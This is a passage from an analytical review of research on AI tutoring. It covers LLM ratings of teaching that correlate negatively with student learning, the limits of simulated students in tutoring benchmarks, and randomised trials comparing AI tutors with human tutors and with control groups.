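| Item | Instrument | Experts' tau with learning | Models' average tau with learning |
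|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | CLASS | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Instructional dialogue | CLASS | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Positive climate | CLASS | – | −0.14 |
| Precision of mathematical language | MQI | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Remediation of errors | MQI | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Teacher's explanations | MQI | – | −0.21 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | MQI | – | −0.12 |

The models' average over all seven items was −0.16, with an interval from −0.21 to −0.11. The models that agreed best with the experts did not track student learning any better, and in many cases tracked it worse. Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve the problem.

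Hardy and Kim treat the gap between models' agreement with experts and their agreement with learning as their central finding. But the experts' own ratings hardly track learning, so copying them could not have helped a model much. If a model agreed with the experts at 0.5, and the experts agreed with learning at 0.07, copying the experts would add only about 0.035 to the model's agreement with learning. The experts' figures are also uncertain. With about 300 teachers, the sampling margin around a tau near zero is roughly 0.07 either way, so a value of 0.02 cannot be distinguished from zero.

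Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue more generally in *Beyond Agreement* that developers of educational AI rely too heavily on agreement between human raters when deciding which labels are good enough, and should also check whether the labels help to improve learning. The NCTE figures support their argument, since a model could match these observers perfectly and still be a poor guide to which classes would make progress.

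The weak link between experts' ratings and learning cannot explain why the models' figures are negative, though, because a model that rated lessons at random would score about zero. On behaviour management, the models' average is so far below zero that reversing their ratings would apparently give a better guide to learning than the trained observers' ratings do. The models' ratings probably depend on something in the transcripts that happens to accompany lower gains in these schools, since it seems unlikely that sixteen models recognised effective teaching and then consistently rated it lower.

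### Weighting votes by benchmark score

Hardy and Kim tested whether models that do better on a pedagogy exam, the Pedagogy Benchmark, should count for more when several models rate a lesson together, as they should if knowledge of pedagogy helps a model recognise good teaching. They averaged the models' ratings, weighting each by the model's benchmark score. They report that both this method and unanimous voting sharply worsened agreement with learning on several aspects of teaching. For remediation of errors, the median tau with learning fell from about −0.15 for individual models to about −0.28 for the weighted groups, a statistically significant difference.

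Hardy and Kim conclude that benchmark knowledge does not translate into reliable recognition of effective teaching. That is a reasonable warning to anyone planning to weight models' ratings by their exam scores, but the scores may have had little to do with the decline. Three models that score 60, 80 and 90 percent on the exam would get 26, 35 and 39 percent of the vote, not far from a third each. The weights matter mainly when a plain average would leave two lessons tied, because the rating from the model with the higher exam score then breaks the tie. Hardy and Kim also got similar results with other benchmarks as weights, including a general knowledge test, as one would expect if the exact weights made little difference. Averaging itself could explain the decline, because it cancels out the models' individual quirks and leaves what they have in common. If they share a tendency to prefer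 the wrong lessons, the average will show it more clearly than any one model does.

Comparing the weighted vote with an equally weighted one would separate the effect of the exam from the effect of averaging. A researcher would also need to correlate the sixteen models' exam scores with how closely their judgements match what students learn, to see whether the exam ranks models usefully for this task. Without these analyses, the weighted vote is weak evidence that higher-scoring models judge teaching worse than lower-scoring ones.

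In the other method, Hardy and Kim kept only the lessons that every model in a group rated the same. On these lessons, tau between the models' ratings of behaviour management and student learning fell below −0.2, meaning that higher ratings tended to go with less learning. Tutoring benchmarks that use a model as judge could have a similar problem. Rescoring TutorMoments replays with another company's model could show whether Claude favours its own replies, but not whether both companies' models share a mistaken idea of good teaching.

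### How much the choice of model matters

To find out where the errors came from, Hardy and Kim put the ratings and value-added on a common scale and took the squared difference between them for every combination of model, prompt, item and transcript. They then used a statistical model to divide the variation in these errors among the four factors and their interactions.

Differences between models that held across all lessons, items and prompts accounted for 4.8 percent of the variation, and differences between prompts for 1.0 percent. The interaction of model, item and transcript accounted for 19 percent, so one model might come closest on remediation in one lesson and another on behaviour management in the next, with none closest overall. All effects involving the model or the prompt add up to about half of the variation, but Hardy and Kim estimate that the choice of model and prompt reliably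 accounts for only 15 percent. They conclude that looking for a better model or rewriting the prompt is unlikely to make such ratings useful.

About 59 percent of the variation in the human experts' errors depended on the rubric item, alone or in combination with the part of the lesson, compared with 15 percent for the models. Hardy and Kim take this to mean that the experts' errors come mostly from what the rubric asks them to rate, as theory would predict, while the models' errors are less stable.

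The model's 4.8 percent share is compatible with differences between models that matter to a buyer in practice. Suppose the ratings from half of all models correlate with learning at 0.2 and those from the other half at −0.2. A buyer would much prefer a model from the first half. With ratings and value-added both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the average squared difference between them would be 2 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 for the better models and 2.4 for the worse ones. The squared differences for individual lessons would vary far more, with a variance of about 8.3 if both measures follow a bell curve. The gap between the two groups would add only 0.16 to that variance, or about 2 percent of the total.

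Three prompts are also too few to estimate the prompt's share precisely. In a companion analysis that accounted for whether each rating was too high or too low, the interval for that share ran from 0 to 47 percent. The average relationship with learning was negative on all seven items, which is stronger evidence against simply choosing another model or prompt.

### Could the data be at fault?

Value-added is measured over a teacher's whole year, while a rating covers a few minutes of one lesson. An excellent teacher may spend those minutes handing back homework. Random mismatches like this push tau towards zero, but only a systematic effect could turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

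Hardy and Kim acknowledge that the choice of test lessons may have introduced hidden confounding. They therefore repeated the analysis with controls including district, class size, prior attainment and students' background, and gave more weight to segments typical of the teacher. They report that the conclusions held and became stronger. They also controlled for teachers' knowledge of mathematics and of common student misconceptions, which is debatable because that knowledge is part of what makes a teacher good at dealing with errors. Controlling for it may remove some of the differences in teaching that the ratings are supposed to capture. Still, the simpler analysis had already given a negative figure for remediation.

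The models also had less information than the observers, because they read a transcript while the observers watched a video. The transcript doesn't show a teacher quieting two children with a glance, but a teacher who struggles to keep order may say "eyes on me" twenty times. *Validating AI-Generated Classroom Observations* found signs that models favour explicit verbal cues over contextual evidence when they make broad judgements about teaching. If models give higher ratings to teachers who talk more about behaviour, and the calmest classes need the least of that talk, their ratings would be negatively correlated with learning. This is conjecture, but it would fit with behaviour management having the most negative figure in the table.

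The transcripts contain some useful information about learning. Hardy trained small models on the NCTE lessons and the observers' scores, using five methods of turning sentences into numbers. Ratings from the best models correlated with expert ratings at above 0.65 on CLASS. As training brought the models' ratings closer to the experts', the ratings taken together also aligned better with value-added. But on some individual items, that alignment fell as training continued. Hardy suggests that the models had begun to fit the raters' habits, and that perfect agreement with raters may be the wrong goal for a tool meant to predict learning.

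Rivedal, in *New research reveals whether AI can judge teaching as well as people*, describes a German study that linked lessons to learning more directly. It used videos of 92 lessons on quadratic equations, taught by 46 teachers to 1,132 students. The students were tested before and after the filmed lessons, without a year of other teaching in between. Machine-learning models trained on human ratings gave more reliable scores than people on 11 of 18 aspects of teaching. Some of the scores were associated with higher post-test results, some with lower ones, and many showed no relationship. With only 46 teachers, weak relationships could easily appear positive or negative by chance. The study again shows that reliable ratings can be poor predictors of learning, though it does not reproduce the consistently negative pattern in the American data.

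### Would newer models do better?

*Knowledge without Wisdom* tested models including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3.3, LearnLM 1.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a Stanford summary. All are at least a year behind the current leaders, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several years old. Models have since improved at related tasks. For example, Bernado and colleagues' pipeline with Claude Opus 5 recognised talk moves much better than earlier prompted models, though it also learned from expert labels.

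Hardy and Kim doubt that larger models will solve the problem. Real elementary-school talk is almost absent from the internet, largely because the law protects children's records, so every company trains its models on much the same text, with little of the conversation these ratings depend on. This would explain why the models agree with each other, and it is a reason to expect later models to agree too. But this is an inference, because Hardy and Kim compared finished models and did not vary the training data. Newer models given a full lesson or a detailed rubric might also do better than the older ones did with a short extract.

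They argue that simple prompting is not enough to make language models rate teaching well, though they do not rule out that models could do it. They also argue that anyone building a classroom tool on these models has to show that it overcomes the known problems. That is a fair demand for a product that scores teachers or advises them on their lessons, because bad advice could waste a class's learning time. It applies less directly to an AI tutor, since rating a teacher and responding to a student are different tasks.

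## Do real students behave like the students in benchmarks?

A tutor's replies depend on what the student says, so a tutor's score in conversation partly reflects the student. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives two versions of a physics chat in which a chatbot asks whether the student remembers how to work out one component of a gradient. In the first, the student suggests the right expression, and the chatbot confirms it and asks for the next step. In the second, the student asks for the general formula, and the chatbot supplies it and repeats its question. The chatbot scores 4 on a five-point scale for scaffolding in the first version and 3 in the second.

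A ranking of tutors could therefore change if the students in a benchmark are more cooperative than the students who use the product. Neagu and colleagues looked for this difference in nine collections of tutoring chats.

### Nine collections of chats

Four of the collections come from research on tutoring benchmarks. Three come from chatbots that real students used and that developers had instructed to scaffold, and two come from chatbots without that instruction. The paper reports 9,490 chats in total, but the counts in its tables add up to 9,098.

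GPT-5 mini, a language model, scored every exchange on two measures, chatbot scaffolding and student uptake. Chatbot scaffolding runs from 1, for giving the answer, to 5, for a short question that targets the student's exact difficulty and leaves the thinking to the student. Human tutors' replies get the same kind of score. Student uptake is how far the student follows the tutor's questions and suggested steps. A student gets +1 for just answering the tutor's question, +0.5 for answering and adding a thought, 0 for sharing control of the direction, −0.5 for asking a different question instead, and −1 for rejecting the tutor's approach. Each chat's score is the average over its exchanges.

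| Collection | Tutor | Students | Mean scaffolding | Mean uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human | Simulated, school maths | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | Human | Real and simulated, school maths | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | Human | Real, school maths | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | Model | Simulated, school literacy | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA | Chatbot told to scaffold | Real, school maths | 4.05 | 0.68 |
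| RECIPE4U | Chatbot told to scaffold | Real, university English writing | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | Chatbot told to scaffold | Real, university science and engineering | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat | Ordinary chatbot | Real, university computing | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | Ordinary chatbot | Real, university maths | 1.41 | −0.07 |

An average score can hide the turn when a student stops cooperating. A student who answers three questions and then demands the solution gets (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4, or 0.5, which looks like steady cooperation. In a similar StemChat conversation, the chatbot gave a high level of scaffolding for several turns, then revealed the answer when the student explicitly demanded it. A benchmark with a student who never demanded the answer would have recorded only the scaffolding.

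The table doesn't show that real students are less cooperative than simulated ones. In QATD2k, real children working with human tutors had uptake as high as that of MathDial's simulated students. The four collections with low uptake all come from universities, and in them the student opened the conversation, whereas in the benchmark collections the tutor opened it with a set problem. Students using CoMTA's chatbot, the only one at school level, had an uptake of 0.68, but CoMTA's makers had selected examples of effective use. The students' age, the machine tutor and the freedom to choose the topic could each explain part of the gap, but these data can't separate their effects.

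Uptake is near zero for the two ordinary chatbots partly because of how it is defined, too. When a chatbot gives a full solution, the student has no question to answer, so almost anything the student says next counts as setting a new direction.

### How reliable are the two measures?

Neagu and colleagues checked the scaffolding measure on 550 pairs of teacher replies from MathTutorBench's training data, each with one good and one poor example. GPT-5 mini scored the good reply higher in 516 pairs, or 93.8 percent, and tied the two in 32. This shows that it can tell clear cases apart by MathTutorBench's standard, which was one of four sources for the scoring rules. But a score of 3 may not mean the same in a writing lesson as in a mathematics chat. The rules also penalise a chatbot for confirming an answer the student has already found, which happens often in real use.

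Two people read 282 chats and said whether they agreed with GPT-5 mini's scores for uptake. On average, they agreed with the scores for 78.9 percent of the chats. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.58. Both saw the scores first, and people are more likely to accept a score they have been shown than to arrive at it themselves.

The raters agreed least with the scores for chats that averaged about 0.5, accepting only 57 percent of them. They found it hard to tell a student who simply answers from one who answers and adds something. All four benchmark averages fall between 0.59 and 0.80, so the differences among them mean little. The raters accepted 81 to 94 percent of scores in the bins at or below zero, so the contrast with the ordinary chatbots is much more reliable.

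### Does more scaffolding bring more uptake?

The rank correlation between scaffolding and uptake was about 0.02 in the benchmark chats. Nearly all of the students in these chats cooperated, so uptake varied little, which left little to predict. The correlation was 0.35 among the chatbots told to scaffold and 0.31 among the others, though it varied a lot between collections.

Neagu and colleagues call the link negligible, but a correlation of 0.35 seems too large for that description. It still doesn't show that scaffolding makes students cooperate, because students' behavior can also affect the scaffolding score. The chatbot has more reason to ask questions when a student answers them, and it may lower its score by giving the solution to a student who demands it, as in the StemChat conversation. GPT-5 mini also scored both measures in a single step, so one score may have influenced the other.

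### When is it sensible to ignore the tutor?

Students who ask for help may want just enough to carry on with the work, which researchers call instrumental help-seeking, or they may want someone else to do it, which is called executive help-seeking. Instrumental help-seeking is usually a good habit, but researchers associate executive help-seeking with avoiding work and shallow learning.

Neagu and colleagues argue that students may bypass a chatbot's questions for more than one reason. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a direct answer more than another hint, and ignoring a machine doesn't feel rude. Neagu and colleagues reproduce a CoMTA exchange in which a student recognises a quadratic equation and the chatbot asks for the quadratic formula. The student asks, "can I solve this using the a*c method?" That reply scores −0.5, although a mathematics teacher would hope to see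 a student choosing between two methods.

Uptake measures who is steering the conversation, not effort or learning. In a MathsChat exchange, the chatbot provides a full worked solution and the student replies with their own working, perhaps to check it. That reply gets −1, the lowest possible score. A student who answers every question with "I don't know" gets +1, the highest, because the rules count that as following the tutor.

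There is also evidence that students hand too much of their work to AI. Neagu and colleagues cite a study of programming students who often passed tasks to a chatbot instead of reasoning through them. In another study they cite, students who wanted to master the material tended to ask about concepts, while those who wanted to avoid work tended to ask how to implement a solution. Zhang and colleagues cite research that links AI use to over-reliance and loss of skill. In one experiment they cite, an AI tool without a sound teaching design improved students' performance during practice but lowered it when they later worked without help.

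These findings are compatible with the argument that bypassing can be sensible, because students want different things and what a student wants may change from day to day. Neagu and colleagues' examples show that some bypassing is reasonable, but they have no data on what the students learned, so they can't tell how much of it is reasonable. I expect executive help-seeking to be common in assessed coursework, where a finished answer earns marks. It is often impossible to tell from the wording of a request whether the bypassing is reasonable. It would help to have a record of the student's earlier attempts and time spent on the problem, and to see whether the student can later solve a similar problem without the chatbot.

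A benchmark therefore needs to test what a tutor does after a student refuses to answer its question. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that some researchers already use simulated students who press the tutor for the answer. Those tests measure how well a tutor resists that pressure, but not whether it recognises when a student needs to be shown a step.

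### Simulated students make the wrong mistakes

Besides reproducing refusals, a simulated student has to make believable mistakes and hold on to them for a believable time. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real chats between middle-school students and human tutors on Eedi, a mathematics platform. At each student turn in 382 conversations, a model read the chat so far and predicted the student's next message, which the researchers compared with the real one.

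When GPT-4.1 was given a simple instruction to act like a student, half of its replies were the same kind as the real student's, such as an answer or a request for information. When the tutor asked a question, the model and the student were both right or both wrong 59 percent of the time. When the real student made an error, the model made the same error only 2 percent of the time. Models given such prompts mostly answered correctly and seldom went off topic or just acknowledged what the tutor had said.

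Smaller models trained on real student turns did better at most of this, matching the student's kind of move up to 68 percent of the time, but the best reproduced only 8 percent of the errors. Their turns were also too short. One model averaged 2.3 words a turn, compared with 4.1 for real students and 10.9 for a prompted model that had seen an example chat.

Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because a real student asked the same question twice might answer differently. Scarlatos and colleagues had no measure of how well one human could predict another, so there is no realistic maximum to compare the 2 percent with. The excess of correct answers is stronger evidence because it appears across the replies as a whole and doesn't depend on predicting any particular one.

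Giving the model more information has limited benefit. When GPT-4.1 received a summary of the student's behaviour in the whole conversation, including the part still to come, it reproduced 19 percent of the errors. The simulated student in the TutorMoments replays has a similar advantage, but Zhang and colleagues still found it "unnaturally successful" and describe it as a placeholder. It runs on a much newer model than GPT-4.1, so the problem hasn't disappeared as models have improved.

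### Can a model play an average fourth-grader?

*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tests whether models at least get the same proportion of questions wrong as real students. The researchers gave 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. For each question, NAEP publishes the percentage of students who chose each option.

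The researchers put models and students on one scale with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The average student has an ability of 0. If 73 percent of students answer a question correctly, its difficulty is about ln(0.27 / 0.73), or −1. A model with an ability of 1 would have an 88 percent chance of answering it correctly. If students' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as the researchers assume, that model would be at the 84th percentile. The percentiles depend on this assumed spread, so small differences between them don't mean much.

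Without instructions to play a student, the models scored on average about 36 percentile points away from the average student, and most scored far above. Telling them to answer like an average student in the right grade reduced the gap only to about 27 points. OpenAI's o3-mini hardly changed, staying at the 98th percentile in fourth-grade mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B overshot, falling from the 98th percentile to the 5th in fourth-grade reading. GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to average in fourth-grade mathematics, at the 45th percentile, but was at the 12th in eighth grade. No combination of model and prompt performed like an average student across both subjects and all three grades, and two models trained for teaching did no better than general ones.

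These models are old, and newer ones may be better at playing a weaker student. But newer models are also more capable, so they have more ability to hide. *AdaTutor* (2026), which trains a tutor with simulated students, still lists the risk that a simulated student will revert to the model's own level of competence. It checks whether each reply fits the knowledge gaps assigned to the student.

A model that scores at the 50th percentile could still be a poor substitute for a child. Srivatsa and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so a model could match the average while missing questions that children find easy. A tutoring benchmark also needs information about how students react to hints, which a multiple-choice test doesn't provide.

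### Thirty days with a simulated learner

EduClaw-Bench relies more on its simulated learners than the replays do, because it follows them through 30 days of tutoring. Edtech Insiders reports that its makers based the learners on real knowledge-tracing data. Knowledge tracing uses a student's record of right and wrong answers to estimate what the student has mastered. If a student misses four fraction questions and then gets six right, her estimated mastery of fractions rises.

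Such records tie a simulated learner to the progress of actual students, which is better than inventing a character in a prompt, but they rarely show what the student was thinking. *From Learner Behavior to Reusable Skills for Effective and Efficient Learner Simulation* (2026) notes that most educational datasets contain only outcomes or final answers, so its researchers collected the main ideas and intermediate steps of 2,000 Chinese high-school students in mathematics and physics. Even these records don't show what the same student would have done with a different tutor.

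Adak and colleagues warn that small errors in a simulated learner can build up over many sessions and distort the ranking of tutors. Suppose a real student has a 95 percent chance of keeping a misconception from one day to the next, and a simulated student has a 90 percent chance. The two look much alike after a day, but after 30 days, 21 percent of real students would still have the misconception, compared with 4 percent of simulated ones.

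If the students in EduClaw-Bench learn too easily, as simulated students usually do, real students would probably have been harder to tutor. That makes the finding that hardly any system tutored well for the whole month more believable than a positive result would have been. The size of any learning gain, or the order of two tutors with similar results, is much less reliable.

### What an unrealistic student can still test

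Adak and colleagues recommend judging a simulated student by its intended use. One that is good enough for ranking questions by difficulty may be useless for testing a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

A comparison of what tutors do at one moment depends little on how realistic the simulated student is. In a TutorMoments replay, the model writes its first reply before the simulated student has spoken, so if one model explains the whole method and another asks what the student has tried, the simulated student didn't cause the difference. Later replies depend partly on the simulation, and a simulated student who catches on too quickly gives every tutor an early chance to push for rigor. Zhang and colleagues limit this problem by keeping the replays short, but they don't score the first reply alone because a strategy such as breaking a problem into parts often takes several turns.

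A benchmark can rank tutors unfairly even if it tests them all with the same simulated student. Suppose one tutor explains a step clearly and helps 60 percent of students, while another asks a question that helps 80 percent of the students who try to answer it and none of the others. If 95 percent of simulated students try, the second tutor helps 76 percent of them and ranks first. If only half of real students try, it helps 40 percent of them, fewer than the first tutor. Cooperative simulated students therefore give an advantage to tutors that rely on cooperation, and tutoring benchmarks often reward those tutors.

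Researchers can test whether a ranking of tutors depends on the simulated student by repeating the evaluation with a different one. *PEARL* (2026), a study that trains a tutor to teach by questioning, does this with two other kinds of simulated student. A ranking that stays the same is more reliable than one that changes, but all the simulated students may share the same readiness to learn. Only a comparison with real students can rule that out, and *EvalConvoLearn* (Moreau-Pernet, 2026) offers an open-source framework for making one.

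Simulated students need to be most realistic when they are used to estimate learning, because they have to change in response to good and bad teaching as real students would. None of the evidence here shows that current simulations do. When a simulated student scores higher after a conversation, as in EducationQ, the gain may come from knowledge the model already had. Testing with real students avoids that problem, but researchers still have to measure the learning. *StudentBench* (2026) used real learners and also counted six signs of good tutoring in the transcripts, but did not check whether those signs predicted how much anyone learned. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues examined, 10 measured learning in real students, and only one tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material.

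## What do trials with students say about the value of benchmark scores?

Researchers could test whether a benchmark ranks models by how well they teach by running several models in the same product, assigning students to them at random, and then testing the students without any AI. If students learned most with the top-ranked models, a school would have good reason to trust the ranking. Hardly anyone has run such a trial. Most experiments compare students who have an AI tool with students who don't. This is true of every study in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of experiments that tested students without help. That comparison can show whether a product helped its users, but not whether a different model would have helped them more.

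### Thirteen models on one exam

*StudentBench* comes closest to answering this question. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the company Handshake AI ran a two-month trial with 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, using questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Each participant took a 27-question test of mathematical or verbal reasoning, spent an hour with a tutor, and then took a second test with new questions and no help. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of 13 AI models, a human tutor on a video call, or a control group that watched unrelated videos instead. All the models used the same two simple prompts and little other software, so differences in learning between them would mostly reflect the model.

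Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than the control group (interval 4.08 to 8.21), and by about as much as students with a human tutor. But the trial was too small to rank the models by how much students learned. Individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and each model taught only about 150 sessions, so the difference between any two models is uncertain by nearly four points either way, more than half the effect of tutoring. Detecting a two-point difference four times out of five would have required about 1,000 sessions per model. The paper lists five clear differences between the models, including lesson planning and cost, but none in learning.

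The same noise would weaken any comparison between these gains and an exam ranking. Suppose the models' true effects on learning have a standard deviation of one point. Sampling error in each model's average gain has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the reliability of the gains is 1 / (1 + 1.3²), or about 0.37. A true correlation of 0.8 with exam scores would then appear as about 0.49. The paper gives combined gains for 12 models, and with that many, the 95% confidence interval around 0.49 runs from −0.12 to 0.83.

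There are a few hints that a model's reputation is a poor guide to how much students learn from it. Expert tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems and preferred Anthropic's, especially those by its Opus models. Yet among the strongest quarter of students on the mathematical part, students of Google's Gemini models had four of the five largest average gains. The researchers call this finding exploratory. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model that cost about seven cents a session, produced gains statistically equivalent to those of human tutors, while GPT-5.5 Pro cost $21.24 a session. But "equivalent" here allows a difference of about four points, so a better model could still have a useful advantage.

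### One model in two products

A better-known experiment, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), compared two products that ran on the same model, GPT-4. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in three grades in Turkey took part. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a plain chat window much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual resources, such as the textbook. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

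KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that during practice, students with GPT Base solved 48 percent more problems correctly than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127 percent more. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the control group. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed this harm, but the GPT Tutor group's practice gains did not carry over to the exam.

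Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students copied the chatbot's answers, including flawed ones, without understanding them and misjudged how much they had learned. Students with GPT Tutor had to attempt the problems themselves.

Both products used GPT-4, so any score for the model alone would have been the same for both. A school could not have learned from a model leaderboard that only one of them would lower its students' exam marks.

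This shows that a model's score isn't enough to predict learning, but the score could still be useful. Bastani and colleagues tested only one model, so they could not tell whether a better one would have helped. A fuller experiment would test two models in both products. If students learned more with the higher-scoring model in both, the ranking would be a fair guide to choosing a model, even if the choice of product mattered more. But the ranking might hold in only one product. A more accurate model might give better hints in GPT Tutor, while in GPT Base it would give students more correct answers to copy and even less reason to work through the problems.

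The argument also applies less to benchmarks that test a finished product with its prompt. In the TutorMoments replays, for example, the same models scored very differently under two prompts. Such a benchmark would still have to reward the right behaviour, and later trials give conflicting evidence about what that is. Walker, Fesler and colleagues, who reviewed the research for Stanford University in November 2026, describe a trial by Cao and colleagues in which GPT-5 gave feedback to 199 American college students. Students who got the answer and an explanation immediately did better on a later test than those who got encouragement and hints first. Fütterer and colleagues added prompts about motivation or learning strategies to a GPT-4o chatbot and found that 241 German students learned no more than with standard ChatGPT.

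A trial by Chung and colleagues, also in the Stanford review, isolated the effect of one part of a product, the order of practice problems. For five months, 770 Taiwanese high-school students used the same GPT-4o tutor in a programming course. Some received problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, and others in an order that adapted to how they worked. The adaptive order raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. A benchmark of GPT-4o's tutoring replies would not have measured this difference.

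### What the Stanford reviews found

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) found only 20 papers with strong evidence about the effects of AI on students or teachers, and none of them tested a tool for students in American schools. By November, Walker and colleagues had added 32 of 868 new papers, bringing the total to 52. Of the 868, 201 reported randomised trials or quasi-experiments (studies that compare similar groups without assigning them at random). Five of the added studies tested tools for students in American schools, and most of the others took place in universities.

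Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help students learn when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. In a trial they describe of 211 American undergraduates, students who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI knew more about it both immediately and a week later. Students who mainly had the AI draft their essays wrote better ones while they had access to it, but lost that advantage when they later wrote without it. The essay comparison is weaker evidence because students chose how to use the AI.

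In the trials, students often enjoyed working with AI more without learning more, and educational tools didn't always beat general chatbots. In the studies of teachers and teaching assistants, AI suggestions helped assistants write more and better feedback without taking longer. The longest follow-ups to find lasting gains for students came about a week after the lesson, so there is little evidence about whether gains last a term or a year.

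Most of the papers in the review are preprints, and a language model did the first screening, so the review may have missed relevant studies. A bigger limitation for judging a leaderboard is that none of the comparisons in the review's findings is between two models in the same product.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of separate studies, don't solve the problem. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses on AI in education. All were positive, and the audit found serious flaws in them. Even a sound average across dozens of products would not show which model to use in a new one.

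### AI tutors compared with human tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on the Eedi mathematics platform. In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools answered short sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers randomly assigned each student to receive either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor whenever they got the first question in a set wrong. They also randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted before the student saw it.

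The table shows the percentage of students who succeeded at each later step.

| Later step | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the same question | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Answering any follow-up question on the topic correctly | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| Answering the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

LearnLM's lead over the human tutors on the next topic was 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it may have been somewhat better or no better. The supervising tutors left 74.4 percent of its messages unchanged. When they stepped in, they most often changed the pace, because LearnLM had kept asking questions after the student lost patience. The trial therefore tested LearnLM with tutors who could correct its pace, and the model alone might have done worse.

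Two Cambridge studies reported in December 2026 were less favourable to AI. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI teaching as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback. Such results can help a school decide whether to pay for human tutors, but they don't help it choose which AI model to buy.

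The other study, by Megan Ennion, a doctoral student at Cambridge, tested a simplified version of Khanmigo, the AI tutor made by the education charity Khan Academy. Sixth-form students attempted up to eight mathematics questions designed to be too hard for them, with help from the AI tutor, a teacher or the internet (Ennion, 2025, *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*). Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of the results, *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), covers the answers of 149 students. Those with the teacher solved the most problems. After the task, 5.8 percent of them reported feeling stressed, compared with 19.2 percent of those with the AI tutor and 32 percent of those with a search engine. But students had help throughout, so the number of problems they solved doesn't show who learned most. It is closer to Bastani and colleagues' practice results than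 to their exam results.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies led by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. An Arizona school district gave 6,000 middle-school students access to Goblins, a math practice website with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less. At the university, Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Students in those courses were less engaged and got lower grades than students whose professors taught without it.

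The studies differed in product, age group, subject and outcome, so nobody can attribute their opposite results to the AI models. Only the Maryland study was a randomised trial. The keenest users of Goblins may have been more motivated students who would have done well anyway, as Barshay points out. The Maryland result rests on only 30 professors, so a few unusually good or bad courses could have affected it.

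### What a model's score leaves out

An AI tutor can help only the students who use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Within each school, Oreopoulos and Low assigned some grades to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily sessions for students who were behind in mathematics. The other grades continued their usual remedial lessons, which often included other software. Assignment to Khan Academy raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and they estimate a gain of 0.14 for a student who took part for a full year. Khan Academy emphasises the higher figure and notes that it measures a benefit beyond that of the other software.

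These gains are similar to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI, possibly because students made little use of Khanmigo. Almost every student tried it, but according to the chat records, the median student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. If a better model raised a student's chance of understanding a mistake by ten percentage points whenever the student talked to it, a student who did so in 17 percent of those sessions would improve by an average of 1.7 points across them.

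Greater use doesn't guarantee more learning, either. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in American elementary schools in which human tutors got students to use a literacy platform more, but the students' achievement didn't rise.

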